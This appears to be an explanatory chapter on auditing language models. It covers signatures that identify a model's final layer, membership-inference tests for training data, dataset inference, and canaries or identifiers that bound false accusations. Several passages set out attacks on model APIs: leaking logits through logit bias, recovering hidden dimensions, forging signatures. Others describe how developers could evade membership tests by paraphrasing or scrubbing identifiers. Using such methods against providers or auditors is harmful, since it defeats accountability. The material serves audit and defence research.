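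APIs that hide every probability but still allow logit bias can also leak logits. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues recovered logits from token choices alone, using about four queries per logit. Their method gave only the gaps between logits, since adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. In October 2026, Chen and Gong showed in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* that rounding in the computer's arithmetic can expose the original logits, including the common amount that can't be recovered even from a full list of probabilities. They succeeded on all 128 inputs they tested with a small Qwen model, on each of three widely used serving systems. A provider can suppress this leak by subtracting the largest logit from all of them before applying the customer's bias.

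### The linear signature

The equations that reveal the hidden dimension can also identify a model. In the toy model, C always equals A + B, D equals A − B, and E equals 2A + B. The output (3, 4, 7, −1, 12) breaks the last rule, so it cannot have come from this W. Such a constraint is called a signature. The model's weights determine it, and an auditor can check it on a single output without knowing the prompt. Signatures differ from fingerprints, which are patterns that emerge over many outputs.

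Two unrelated models with large vocabularies are extremely unlikely to share a signature by chance. Finlayson and colleagues tested this on the Pythia models, whose developers released many checkpoints (copies saved during training). An output from one checkpoint of the smallest model fitted that checkpoint's equations but not the equations of the checkpoints just before and after it or of similar models.

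The signature can also help explain a change in a model's behaviour. If the logits change but the equations still hold, the developer may have altered a hidden prompt or retrained only the earlier layers. If the equations change, the developer has changed the final layer.

Anyone who can collect enough outputs can forge the linear signature. For example, adding the first two rows of the toy table gives (7, 1, 8, 6, 15), which satisfies all three equations. The forger does not need to know W or work out the equations, because any weighted sum of genuine outputs satisfies the equations too. For a real model, about d genuine outputs are enough to forge any output the equations allow.

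### The ellipse signature

That forgery would fail a stricter test. Just before the final multiplication, almost all current language models normalise the hidden vector, which means rescaling it to a fixed length. All three hidden vectors in the toy table have length 5, since 3² + 4² = 5², so their endpoints lie on a circle. In d dimensions, the endpoints of vectors with a fixed length lie on a sphere.

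Multiplying by W stretches and rotates that circle or sphere into an ellipse. The stretching is visible in the toy model's logits for A and C, which always satisfy

A² + (C − A)² = 25

This is the equation of a tilted ellipse. The full output lies on an ellipse in the five-dimensional space of logits. For a real model, it lies on a d-dimensional ellipsoid in a space with one dimension for each token in the vocabulary.

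To check an output, an auditor reverses the multiplication and measures the length of the resulting hidden vector. The forged output (7, 1, 8, 6, 15) leads back to h = (7, 1), whose length is about 7.07 instead of 5. Real models usually multiply each entry of the normalised vector by a learned scale γ, and some also add a learned bias β, before applying W. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, therefore compute

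x = (W⁺ℓ − β) / γ

where W⁺ reverses W and ℓ is the centred output. If they scale the sphere to have radius 1, the distance from the ellipse is the difference between the length of x and 1.

They tried the check on outputs from four open-weight models, Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and GPT-OSS. Because the models have different vocabularies, they used only tokens common to all four. They then forged the linear signature by adjusting each model's outputs to satisfy the other models' linear equations, so that only the ellipse could distinguish the models. Each model's outputs were several orders of magnitude closer to its own ellipse than any other model's outputs were. The check also separated the final version of Olmo 2 from the checkpoint just before it.

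This separation is far clearer than what detectors of generated music and images achieve, and geometry gives a good reason to expect it to hold for other models. But the auditor must know W, γ and β. An auditor who suspects that an API is secretly serving an open-weight model can easily get them. For a closed model, the developer would have to share them with someone, such as a trusted verifier.

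A forger without the parameters would have to infer the ellipse from genuine outputs. In d dimensions, the general equation for such a surface has d(d + 3)/2 unknown coefficients, and the forger needs about one output for each. Five points therefore determine an ellipse in two dimensions, but a hidden dimension of 4,096 requires about 8.4 million outputs. If the API reveals only a few logprobs at a time, each output takes roughly d queries. Prompts must also get slightly longer as the forger runs out of short ones, so the total cost of the queries grows roughly as d³ log d.

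The forger must then solve about d² equations in as many unknowns, where d is the model's hidden dimension. Standard methods take time proportional to the cube of the number of unknowns, or d⁶, so doubling d multiplies the time by 64.

Finlayson and colleagues recovered the ellipse of a model with d = 64 quite accurately, so forgery is feasible for very small models. For larger ones, they estimated that the queries would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model priced like GPT-4 Turbo, at OpenAI's September 2025 prices. A wealthy rival could afford $150,000, so calculating the ellipse is probably the bigger obstacle. They projected that this would take thousands of years for a typical 70-billion-parameter model, but they timed the calculation only up to d = 256 and warned readers not to take the projection too seriously.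 A faster algorithm could also shorten the calculation, and nobody has proved that a forger needs to recover the whole ellipse to fake one output.

Some fakes need no calculation. If a model adds no bias, reversing the sign of every logit in a genuine output gives another point on the ellipse, although this would make the least likely token the most likely. More seriously, someone could splice saved genuine outputs into a conversation that never took place. Each set of logprobs would pass the check because the signature covers only one step of the answer, not the sequence.

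### The ranking signature

Even the order of the tokens can identify a model. In the toy model, the value of C equals A plus B, and the value of A equals D plus B. A therefore ranks between C and D for every hidden vector, unless all three tie. Five tokens have 120 possible orders without ties, but this W can produce only 12 of them.

*Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) defines a matrix's feasible rankings as the token orders it can produce. It reports that 352 of the 5,040 possible orders (7%) were feasible for a random matrix with seven tokens and three dimensions. The share shrinks extremely fast as models grow, so a full ranking from one large model is almost certain to be infeasible for any other.

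To test this, the researchers took 100 rankings from a checkpoint of Pythia 70M, then trained the checkpoint for one more step, which changed no weight by more than about 0.0001. They used a standard optimisation method to check whether any hidden vector in the updated model could produce the same rankings, and found none that could produce any of the 100 full rankings.

An auditor often needs only the top part of a ranking, but that part has to be long. For one ranking from Olmo 3 8B, the researchers needed the 2,481 most likely tokens to rule out the version that its developers had further trained to follow instructions. The APIs in Hsiao's survey return at most the top 20.

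Rankings are attractive mainly because they are harder to forge. Forging them means building a matrix that makes a given set of rankings feasible, which Finlayson and colleagues proved is NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe no algorithm can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in a practical amount of time as the problem grows.

The proof uses models with d = 2. As the hidden vector turns through half a circle, neighbouring tokens in the ranking swap places one pair at a time. Mathematicians already knew it was very hard to decide whether a proposed sequence of such swaps could come from any real arrangement of points. Anyone with a general method of forging rankings could use it to decide this too, so forging must be at least as hard.

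NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and a particular model might be easier to imitate. A small experiment suggests that typical cases are also difficult. The researchers tried to fit a 128-by-64 matrix to rankings from another matrix of that size, and usually failed with more than 50 rankings. With 48, three of five attempts succeeded, but when the researchers tested each resulting matrix on 2,000 further rankings, it could not produce any of them. This still falls short of the security of a well-tested cryptographic code, and the proof does not rule out faking a single ranking without building a matrix. Whether a similar shortcut exists for the ellipse signature is also an open question.

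The researchers also used full rankings to recover the hidden dimension and an approximate version of the final layer, because tokens whose ranks rise and fall together tend to have similar rows in W. This weakens one of the defences that Carlini and colleagues proposed in 2024, replacing logit bias with a list of banned tokens. A customer could obtain the whole ranking by repeatedly banning the most likely remaining token and seeing which comes next.

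Returning only part of the ranking would be safer. For Pythia 70M, the top 370 tokens were enough to rule out a similar model in half of the tests, but it took about 16,000 to recover the final layer more accurately than copying the similar model's layer would. A provider could choose a number in between. Finlayson and colleagues suggest returning as many tokens as the model's hidden dimension, which would make that dimension public.

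### What a signature can establish

A matching signature is strong evidence that an output came from a particular final layer, or at least from someone with access to that layer's parameters or saved outputs. A mismatch is much weaker evidence that two models are unrelated, because even slight fine-tuning can change the signature. If a company altered a copy of an open-weight model this way, no test in this section would link the copy to the original.

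A match also reveals little about the rest of the network. Even with perfect logits, an outsider can recover W only up to a change of coordinates, because transforming h and applying the inverse transformation to W leaves every output unchanged. The ellipse narrows this ambiguity to a rotation but cannot remove it. Earlier layers are even harder to determine. Khilar built a toy network in which 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one inner matrix could change without affecting the outputs. That share is high because the toy's inputs used only 8 of its 64 dimensions, but the same kind of ambiguity applies to any part of a network that its inputs do not use.

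None of the three signatures shows what data a developer used. Training on different data would normally change the final layer, but so would another run on the same data with a different random starting point, and nobody knows how to recover a list of texts from W. A developer could also freeze the final layer and train the earlier ones on a disputed book without changing the linear equations.

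## Can membership inference show that a text was in the training data?

To find out whether a developer trained a model on a particular book, an auditor has to test the model on the book itself. Models tend to predict text from their training data slightly better than similar text that wasn't in it, and membership inference tries to detect that difference. Researchers call a text in the training data a member and any other text a non-member.

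Wu and Cao (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, trace membership inference to genetics research showing that published statistics could reveal whether a database included a particular genome. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, applied the idea to classifiers, models that sort records into categories. They could not see the target model's training data, so they trained imitations of it, called shadow models, on records they chose. They then trained another classifier to tell from a shadow model's output probabilities whether a record had been in its training set, and used this classifier on the target model's outputs.

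The method's median accuracy was 94% on models that Google's commercial service had built from 10,000 retail records, and 74% on models from Amazon's. Shokri and colleagues related the method's success to overfitting, in which a model does better on its training records than on new records of the same kind. A large language model has less opportunity to overfit to any one text, because its developer typically trains it on billions or trillions of tokens, most of them about once.

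### Scores for a single text

Most tests on language models start from the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of a text. For a text of N tokens x₁ to x_N,

loss = −(1/N) Σₜ ln p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

A low loss means that the model gave the text a high probability. Suppose we compute two models' losses on the six-token sentence "The keeper fed the lighthouse cat", which was only in model B's training data. The probabilities in this example are invented.

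| Token | Probability in A | −ln p in A | Probability in B | −ln p in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| keeper | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.04 | 3.22 |
| fed | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| the | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| lighthouse | 0.002 | 6.21 | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| cat | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| Average (loss) | | 3.07 | | 2.46 |

Training lowered the average loss by 0.61, and all of the change came from the two surprising words, "keeper" and "lighthouse". The Min-K% score averages the loss over only the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, which are these two words when K is 33. The score is 5.41 for model A and 3.57 for model B. This gap of 1.84 is three times the gap in average loss over all the tokens. In real texts, Min-K% widens the gap less reliably, because training may also change the probabilities of common words.

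Neither score distinguishes text the model has seen from text that is merely easy to predict. A model can give a cliché a very low loss without having seen the exact sentence. One correction divides the loss by the text's size after zlib compression, because repetitive text compresses well and is also easy to predict. Another subtracts a reference model's loss on the same text. If a comparable reference model has a loss of 3.0 on the lighthouse sentence, the difference is close to zero for model A and about −0.5 for model B.

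The reference model should be trained on similar data that does not include the disputed text. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) point out in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* that this is hard to arrange because most developers collect whatever they can from the same web. Most of the reference models tested in the paper gave poor results.

### LiRA

The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, comes from the 2021 paper in which Carlini, Chien and colleagues argued for reporting results at low false positive rates. It uses many reference models instead of one. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, start with a pool of texts and train each reference model on a random half of it. For any text in the pool, about half of the reference models have then seen it. The auditor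 measures the text's loss under every reference model, which gives one distribution of losses for models that saw the text and another for models that did not. The score compares how well the target's loss fits each distribution:

LiRA score = p(target's loss | text in training data) / p(target's loss | text not in training data)

Suppose that the lighthouse sentence has an average loss of 2.5 in models trained on it and 3.0 in the others, and that the losses in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the target's loss is 2.6, the score is about 6.5, which favours membership. But if a single sentence barely affects a large model, the averages might be 2.98 and 3.00. The same loss of 2.6 would then give a score of only 1.2, which is close to 1, the score that favours neither conclusion.

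LiRA comes close to carrying out the coin-flip experiment that defines the null hypothesis, because the auditor trains models with and without the text. It also corrects for how predictable each text is. But it requires training dozens or hundreds of models with a recipe close to the developer's.

### Why early results were misleading

To test commercial models, researchers needed texts whose membership they knew, and many relied on dates. The WikiMIA benchmark treats Wikipedia articles written before 2017 as members and those written after 2023 as non-members. Several studies that split texts this way reported AUCs of around 0.8. But the two groups also differ in subject, vocabulary and the events they mention, so a test could do well by telling old articles from new ones.

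Duan and colleagues removed the date difference by testing the Pythia models, whose training data is a public collection called the Pile. The Pile comes with a held-out test set, so members and non-members could come from the same sources and period. Five kinds of score did little better than guessing. For the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, the AUC on the Pile as a whole was 0.513 for loss, 0.515 for the zlib score, 0.521 for Min-K% and 0.558 for the comparison with a reference model. The AUC stayed below 0.6 for every source except the code site GitHub, where it reached 0.717.

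Membership inference is difficult partly because non-members, the texts that were not in the training data, are rarely wholly new. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in a Wikipedia non-member also appeared in the Pile's training set, and the share was 41% for PubMed Central papers. But when Duan and colleagues changed a few words in members, the tests often classified these near-copies as non-members with more confidence than they did real non-members.

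A bag-of-words classifier is a simple way to check a benchmark for date differences and similar flaws. It uses only which words each text contains and never queries the model under test. If it can still separate the members from the non-members, the benchmark cannot show that a membership test works. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, used this check, as earlier researchers had, and got AUCs between 0.498 and 0.528 on their data. That rules out any obvious difference in vocabulary between their two groups, but the groups could still differ in less obvious ways.

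### A large test of LiRA

The results on Pythia may have been weak because the scores were too crude or because a single pass over a huge dataset leaves little to detect. To try to determine which, Hayes and colleagues ran LiRA on a much larger scale than anyone had before. They trained over 4,000 models resembling GPT-2, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on web text from the C4 dataset. They used 128 reference models per attack because doubling that number improved the AUC by only 0.2%.

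In the main experiment, each model was trained for one pass over its data, with 20 training tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | AUC after one pass |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

LiRA beat guessing at every size, so training on a text leaves a detectable signal, and simpler scores miss some of it. But LiRA never reached 0.7, even though the researchers knew the target's architecture and training method and could draw on the same pool of texts. An outside auditor of a closed model has none of these advantages.

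Even the texts that LiRA scored highest were often not in the training data. For the 140-million-parameter model, 287 of the 1,000 highest-scoring texts were non-members, in a pool where half of the texts were members. If only 10% of the pool had been members, about 78% of the texts above the same threshold would have been non-members. LiRA's classification of a particular text could also change when the researchers changed the random order of the training data.

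Repetition made membership easier to detect. A model with 44 million parameters had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass over its full dataset and 0.744 after two passes over half of it, with the same total number of training tokens. The 140-million-parameter model's AUC rose from 0.573 to 0.797 with ten passes, in a run with a different learning rate from the one in the table. But at low false positive rates, the 44-million-parameter model's second pass did not significantly increase the share of members detected, and at some thresholds that share fell, so these gains are less useful to an accuser than they look.

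The implications for frontier models are only partly clear. Almost no auditor could afford to train even one reference model of that size, so auditors would have to use weaker tests. Hayes and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit on what such tests could achieve in the same setting. A loss score from an API is unlikely to reliably identify an ordinary web page that appeared once in a frontier model's training data.

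The AUCs can't be extrapolated to frontier models because they rose and fell irregularly as models and datasets grew together. With the dataset fixed at about 8.3 million texts, membership inference consistently worked better on larger models. Frontier models are far larger than any in the study, but they also have far more training data, and these two differences may have opposite effects. Developers may also train a model on some sources several times, and copies of a famous book can appear across the web, so an average over random web pages is weak evidence of how well the test would work on such a book.

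A successful test would not show that the model can reproduce the text. Hayes and colleagues checked the 713 training-set members that LiRA had ranked highly. Even the easiest would take more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting the model to continue its opening word for word.

### Tests that need only text

None of these scores is directly available when an API returns no probabilities. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) measure text overlap instead. They give the model the first half of a passage, sample 50 or 100 continuations, and compare each with the real second half. Their coverage score is the share of the real second half that falls inside matching runs of a minimum length or longer. If the minimum is three words and a continuation shares one four-word run with a ten-word second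 half, the coverage is 0.4.

On excerpts from 100 books, this family of tests had an AUC of 0.83 to 0.93 for three versions of GPT-3.5. But half of the excerpts came from famous books presumed to be in the training data, and half from books published after 2023, so this is another split by date. A model could also have learned about the famous books in many other ways.

A comparison in the same study suggests how much the date difference matters. On Wikipedia articles split by date, the coverage score's AUC was 0.84 for GPT-4 and 0.83 for a version of GPT-4o. Hallinan and colleagues then built a harder benchmark from old and new versions of the same articles, and the AUCs fell to 0.57 and 0.55. A capable model can often continue an article about a 2015 event because it has read about the event elsewhere, but it can't do this for an event after its training ended. Comparing two versions of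 one article removes much of that advantage. However, the versions may also share many sentences, which makes them harder to tell apart, so the date difference may not explain the entire fall.

In *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) try to reconstruct the missing probabilities. For each word in a passage, they repeatedly give the model the preceding text, ask for the next word and count how often it matches. Because a small sample misses most unlikely words, they also count words with similar meanings as partial matches. They used ten samples per word for commercial models.

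This estimate alone is weak, with an AUC between 0.55 and 0.62 for a Pythia model on WikiMIA. The researchers then repeated the process with other passages placed in front of the text, first known non-members and then known members, and measured how differently the text's estimated probability responded. This raised the AUC to about 0.85. The full method gave these results on 240 short texts from a benchmark called WikiMIA-25.

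| Model | AUC | Members detected at a 5% false positive rate | API cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.663 | 22.1% | $241 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.782 | 36.5% | $78 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.910 | 67.3% | $267 |

The figure for GPT-5-Chat is impressive for a test that uses only text, and the test costs little to run. But an auditor would need suitable examples with reliable labels. When Niu and colleagues deliberately mislabelled three of the seven passages in each group, the AUC on Pythia fell to 0.487, no better than guessing. Using correctly labelled passages of computer code as examples to test Wikipedia text gave an AUC of 0.565. Artificial examples gave 0.753.

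It is also unclear how much of the commercial result reflects membership. Niu and colleagues do not explain how WikiMIA-25 separates members from non-members, but the original WikiMIA does it by date. If WikiMIA-25 does too, the passages placed in front may help the method tell old text from new. The benchmark also has only about 120 non-members, so a 5% false positive rate means wrongly flagging about six of them. That sample is too small to show how the method would perform at a 0.1% false positive rate.

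The choice of non-members can change results even without a date split. On Wikipedia text, Duan and colleagues report an AUC of 0.514 for the plain loss score on a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, while Niu and colleagues report 0.664 for the same score and model. Niu and colleagues used the benchmark's 7-gram setting, which probably keeps only non-members that share few seven-word sequences with the training data. Such a filter leaves non-members with less text that the model has already seen, but it may also select unusual texts.

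### Tests on image generators

With images, an auditor can give the generator the disputed picture and check how closely the output matches it. *GenAI Confessions* (Bohacek and Farid, 2025) does this with the image-to-image feature of several generators, which takes a starting picture, a caption and a setting for how far the output should depart from the picture. A picture from the training data tends to produce closer copies than a picture from outside it, even at settings that give the starting picture little weight.

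In one study, researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 100 of their own photographs of San Francisco Bay Area streets. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller dataset than the one used in its original training, or pretraining. The photographs left out of the fine-tuning showed similar scenes from the same two days, which made the comparison unusually fair. The membership inference test was 85% accurate, and it detected 74% of the training photographs at a false positive rate of 1%.

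Bohacek and Farid also tested 74 pretraining images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 had apparently memorised, and the figures rose to 93% and 90%. But the non-members in that test were generated by DALL-E 2, so the two groups differed in origin as well as membership. For Midjourney they had only 10 images, which they again compared with generated ones.

Ordinary pretraining images are much harder to detect. In *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a language model to reword a picture's caption, alter the caption's style or change some of its content. They then check how closely the images generated from the new captions still resemble the original picture. They theorize that training associates a picture with many captions similar to its own, so the generated images should change less if the picture was in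 the training data.

Qi and colleagues' test had an AUC of about 0.66 on matched members and non-members for three early versions of Stable Diffusion, and it caught 14–17% of members at a 5% false positive rate. The AUC was 0.67 for version 3.5, where the non-members were pictures that people posted on Flickr from 2025 onwards. Qi and colleagues filtered those pictures to make the two groups look alike, and a classifier could barely distinguish them. They also report that the test beat an earlier method on DALL-E 3, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o. However, the supposed members in that experiment came from the public collection LAION-2B, and outsiders cannot confirm that OpenAI or Google used those pictures.

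Pooling scores from many images separates training images from others much more reliably. With sets of 30 images, the AUC for the early Stable Diffusion models exceeded 0.95. That is plausible, since 30 independent scores with an AUC of 0.66 each would give about 0.99 if they followed bell curves. But pooling also magnifies irrelevant differences. If the disputed images differed in style from the comparison images enough to give an AUC of 0.55 one at a time, sets of 30 would give about 0.75 even if the developer had used none of them.

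### When the developer paraphrases the text

A developer who expects a membership test can prepare for it by rewriting texts before training on them. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 case about training on books, the court relied on documents and the company's admissions, without technical analysis of the model's behaviour. Ertan and colleagues consider a dispute without such admissions. A prosecutor claims that a model learned from a particular text, which the developer may have rewritten before training. The judge cannot see the training data and has to choose a threshold for the test score. The researchers argue that the evidence is reliable only if the score stays nearly the same when the text is rewritten without changing its meaning.

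To test this, the researchers fine-tuned the open-weight model Llama 3.2 3B on text from five sources for three passes. They then repeated the fine-tuning with paraphrases. A language model wrote three versions of each prose section, and the researchers' software chose the one that best combined similar meaning with different wording. Headings, citations and code stayed the same. The prosecutor always tested the original text. The averages below cover eight of the nine attacks, leaving out the bag-of-words control. All figures are for LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights.

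| Source | Average AUC, original training text | Average AUC, paraphrased training text |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Wikipedia | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| General web pages | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Hacker News | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| PubMed | 0.66 | 0.57 |

Paraphrasing the training texts lowered the score of the strongest attack, which compared the model with a reference model, from 0.84–0.92 to 0.67–0.75. At a 1% false positive rate, the attack caught 12–20% of members before paraphrasing and 3–8% after. Paraphrasing did not seem to make the models' answers worse. A panel of language models rated the answers of models trained on paraphrases slightly better on average than those of models trained on the originals.

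Paraphrasing did not remove all the evidence. With full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of the model's weights, the AUC remained between 0.7 and 0.8. A prosecutor could also test many paraphrases of the disputed text, which Ertan and colleagues leave for future work. Paraphrasing also complicates the legal case, because copyright protects the way an author expresses something, and a model trained only on paraphrases may have learned little of that expression. But the developer would still have needed a copy of the original to paraphrase it.

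The experiment covered only fine-tuning, where the model saw a small dataset three times just before the test. Those conditions make membership easier to detect. In pretraining, membership tests on matched texts often score close to chance, so a developer would have little reason to paraphrase an ordinary web page. Paraphrasing would matter more for a text the developer planned to repeat many times, because membership tests work best on repeated texts.

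## Which training-data tests can limit false accusations?

A model's low loss on a disputed book is evidence that it was trained on the book only if models trained without it would rarely have such a low loss. Zhang and colleagues argue that an outsider cannot find out how rare this would be, because that would require retraining the model many times without the book, using data and methods that the developer keeps secret.

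An auditor cannot measure the risk of a false accusation by running the test on many texts that the finished model cannot have seen and counting how many it flags. The risk depends on how often the test would flag the disputed text across models that were not trained on it. In a toy example from Zhang and colleagues, chance events in training give half of these models a low loss on the disputed text, while every model has a high loss on the comparison texts. The auditor would find no false positives among the comparison texts, but would still wrongly accuse half of the innocent developers. The example is extreme, but no number of comparison texts can rule it out.

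Comparison texts written after training ended also reintroduce the date problem that undermined WikiMIA. In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this problem by replacing that benchmark's supposed members with older Wikipedia articles from the Pile's held-out set. The Pythia models had been trained on neither group, yet Min-K% still separated the two with an AUC of 0.7.

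Some researchers compare the disputed texts with very similar texts the model was not trained on. One team compared arXiv papers from the month before OpenLLaMA's training cutoff with papers from the month after, and simple classifiers could not tell the two groups apart. Zhang and colleagues object that this works only for texts published just before the cutoff, so it cannot help the author of a 2015 novel. The developer may also have collected its arXiv papers long before the official cutoff, in which case none of the earlier papers were in the training data.

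### Dataset inference

An auditor can also compare the published text with unpublished drafts, which can match it in date, subject and author, and which the developer cannot have collected. Maini and colleagues base their method, dataset inference, on this idea. They accept that tests on single passages are close to guessing, but authors usually complain about whole books or archives, so an auditor can pool weak evidence from hundreds of passages.

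In this scheme, the author gives published passages and private drafts to an arbiter, such as a court, that can obtain the model's losses. The arbiter computes 52 membership scores for each passage. No single score works on every kind of text, so the arbiter fits a linear model on half of the passages, weighting the scores to separate published text from drafts. It then applies those weights to the other half and uses a t-test, a standard comparison of two averages, to check whether the published passages look more like training data than the drafts do.

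The researchers tested this on Pythia 12B with 1,000 training passages and 1,000 held-out passages from each of the Pile's 20 parts. Every p-value was below their threshold of 0.1, and many were around 10⁻³⁰ or lower. For more than half of the parts, about 100 passages were enough. When they compared held-out passages with each other, no p-value fell below 0.1. But 20 such comparisons are too few to establish a low false positive rate, since even a test with a 5% rate would often produce no false positives in 20 tries.

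Real drafts are also a less fair comparison than the Pile's random split. A finished article is usually more polished than its drafts, so a model might assign it a higher probability even without training on it. An author could avoid this by writing two equally good versions and tossing a coin to decide which to publish.

Even the coin toss would not make the test valid, because publishing a text changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter". A developer then removes every excerpt of the books from its training data but keeps Wikipedia articles, reviews and fan pages. The model would still assign the published text a much higher probability than a version about Leo Osborne, and the test would falsely indicate that the developer had trained on the books. A fair comparison would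 need a version of the internet in which everyone had written about Leo Osborne instead.

This objection is strongest for famous books. It matters much less for an obscure report that nobody quoted, though the author would have to persuade a court that nobody did. Newer versions of dataset inference are designed to work without the model's losses. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) uses only text outputs, but makes an exception for developers who trained on less than half of the disputed samples. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) fine-tunes the suspect model on part of the dataset and measures how much its outputs change on the rest. Neither approach removes the influence of reviews and quotations.

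### The rank lemma

The difficulty disappears if the owner draws the test text at random and nobody else has a reason to write about it. Let X be a list of possible strings and |X| the number of strings on it. The owner draws one at random and publishes it. Later, an auditor computes the model's loss on every string in X and sorts them from lowest to highest. If the model never saw the published string, and the draw did not affect anything else in the training data, then

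chance that the published string ranks in the top k ≤ k / |X|

This is because any finished model that never saw the string ranks the strings in some order, and at most k of them can be in the top k. The owner's draw was independent of the model and equally likely to pick any string on the list, so the chance that it picked one of those k is at most k/|X|. This bound holds for every model that training might have produced, so it also holds on average over all of them.

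The auditor doesn't need to know anything about how the developer trained the model. The test also works on a model that strongly favours certain strings, because a false accusation would require the owner to draw one of those strings by chance.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news publisher that adds a random nine-digit identifier to each article. A model that was not trained on the article has at most a one-in-a-million chance of giving the real identifier one of the 1,000 lowest losses among the billion possibilities. To avoid computing a billion losses, the auditor can compare the real identifier with 999 alternatives drawn at random. If the real one ranks first, the p-value is 0.001. The auditor should choose the rank cutoff before looking at the results, and should remember that a publisher who tests 1,000 articles this way can expect one first place by luck.

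### Identifiers already on the web

Few publishers thought to add random strings before today's models were trained, but many web pages already contain suitable ones. Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, point to shortened web links, cryptocurrency wallet addresses and hashes (random-looking strings that software computes from files). Anyone who knows the format can generate as many new ones as they like. There are about 10⁴⁸ possible addresses on the Ethereum network, so a new one will almost certainly not be in the training data.

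Suppose an archive contains 20 such identifiers, and an auditor ranks each one among 1,000 candidates, the real one and 999 fresh ones. For an innocent model, each has a 0.001 chance of ranking first. The chance that at least two do is

1 − 0.999²⁰ − 20 × 0.001 × 0.999¹⁹ ≈ 0.0002

or about 2 in 10,000. A single first place would be much weaker evidence, since at least one would occur about 2% of the time. The calculation assumes that the identifiers are independent. If software had derived several of them from one another, a single lucky rank could bring others with it.

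Rossi and colleagues used 100 real identifiers from each dataset, with 127 generated alternatives for each. They combined several membership scores and tested whether the real identifiers' ranks were evenly spread, as they should be if the model wasn't trained on the dataset.

| Model | Training datasets tested | p-values for training data | p-values for held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 8 | 0.0001 | 0.066, 0.963 |
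| Pythia 6.9B | 8 | 0.0001–0.0002 | 0.081, 0.614 |
| Pythia 12B | 8 | 0.0001–0.0031 | 0.285, 0.818 |
| OLMo 7B | 7 | 0.0001–0.0003 | 0.896 |

At a threshold of 0.01, the test was right in all 31 comparisons with training data and all 7 with held-out data. The guaranteed limit on false accusations comes from the rank lemma, since seven innocent cases would prove little by themselves. The experiment mainly checks that the generated identifiers are realistic, which matters because small errors in the generator, such as using the wrong letter case, led to false accusations.

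For Pythia 12B on text from the forum network StackExchange, none of the six individual scores had an AUC above 0.51, but the combined test gave a p-value of 0.0001. The test responds to any unevenness in the ranks, including patterns unrelated to familiarity, so a p-value for held-out StackExchange identifiers would have been a useful control.

A developer could try to delete these strings before training. Rossi and colleagues consider this impractical because there are so many formats, and the carefully cleaned Dolma dataset still contains tens of thousands of identifiers. But a developer who wanted to defeat the test might substantially weaken it by replacing the most common hashes, which have fixed lengths and are easy to recognise. The method also works much better for code and technical forums than for novels, and it requires access to the model's losses.

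### Canaries and copyright traps

An author whose work contains no natural identifiers can add canaries to future editions. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding a random string in a web page's code, where a crawler would collect it but a reader would not see it.

The model then has to remember the string. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) inserted made-up sentences into books and trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters from scratch. They could not detect medium-length traps that appeared 100 times. Longer traps reached an AUC of 0.75, but only with many more repetitions, and some tests put 1,000 copies in a single book. Larger models generally memorise more, so they might need fewer repetitions. An AUC of 0.75 can still be useful, because an author who draws traps at random can use the rank lemma to limit false accusations and combine the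 ranks of several traps.

Developers routinely delete duplicate passages to save computing and improve their models, so they can easily remove repeated traps by accident. To avoid this, *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes "fuzzy" traps, whose copies differ slightly. It argues that ordinary quality filters are unlikely to catch traps that resemble human writing, but acknowledges that a developer who looks for them specifically could probably remove them. A string of random characters would be even easier to spot.

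### Marking whole documents

A publisher can also spread a random choice through the document instead of adding a string. In a common type of watermark, a secret random key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and a language model writes the text with a slight bias toward green ones. A model trained on enough of this text acquires some of that bias. In an illustration from Zhang and colleagues, the suspect model's answer contains 28 green tokens, where chance would give about 9. The probability of such a result by chance is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴.

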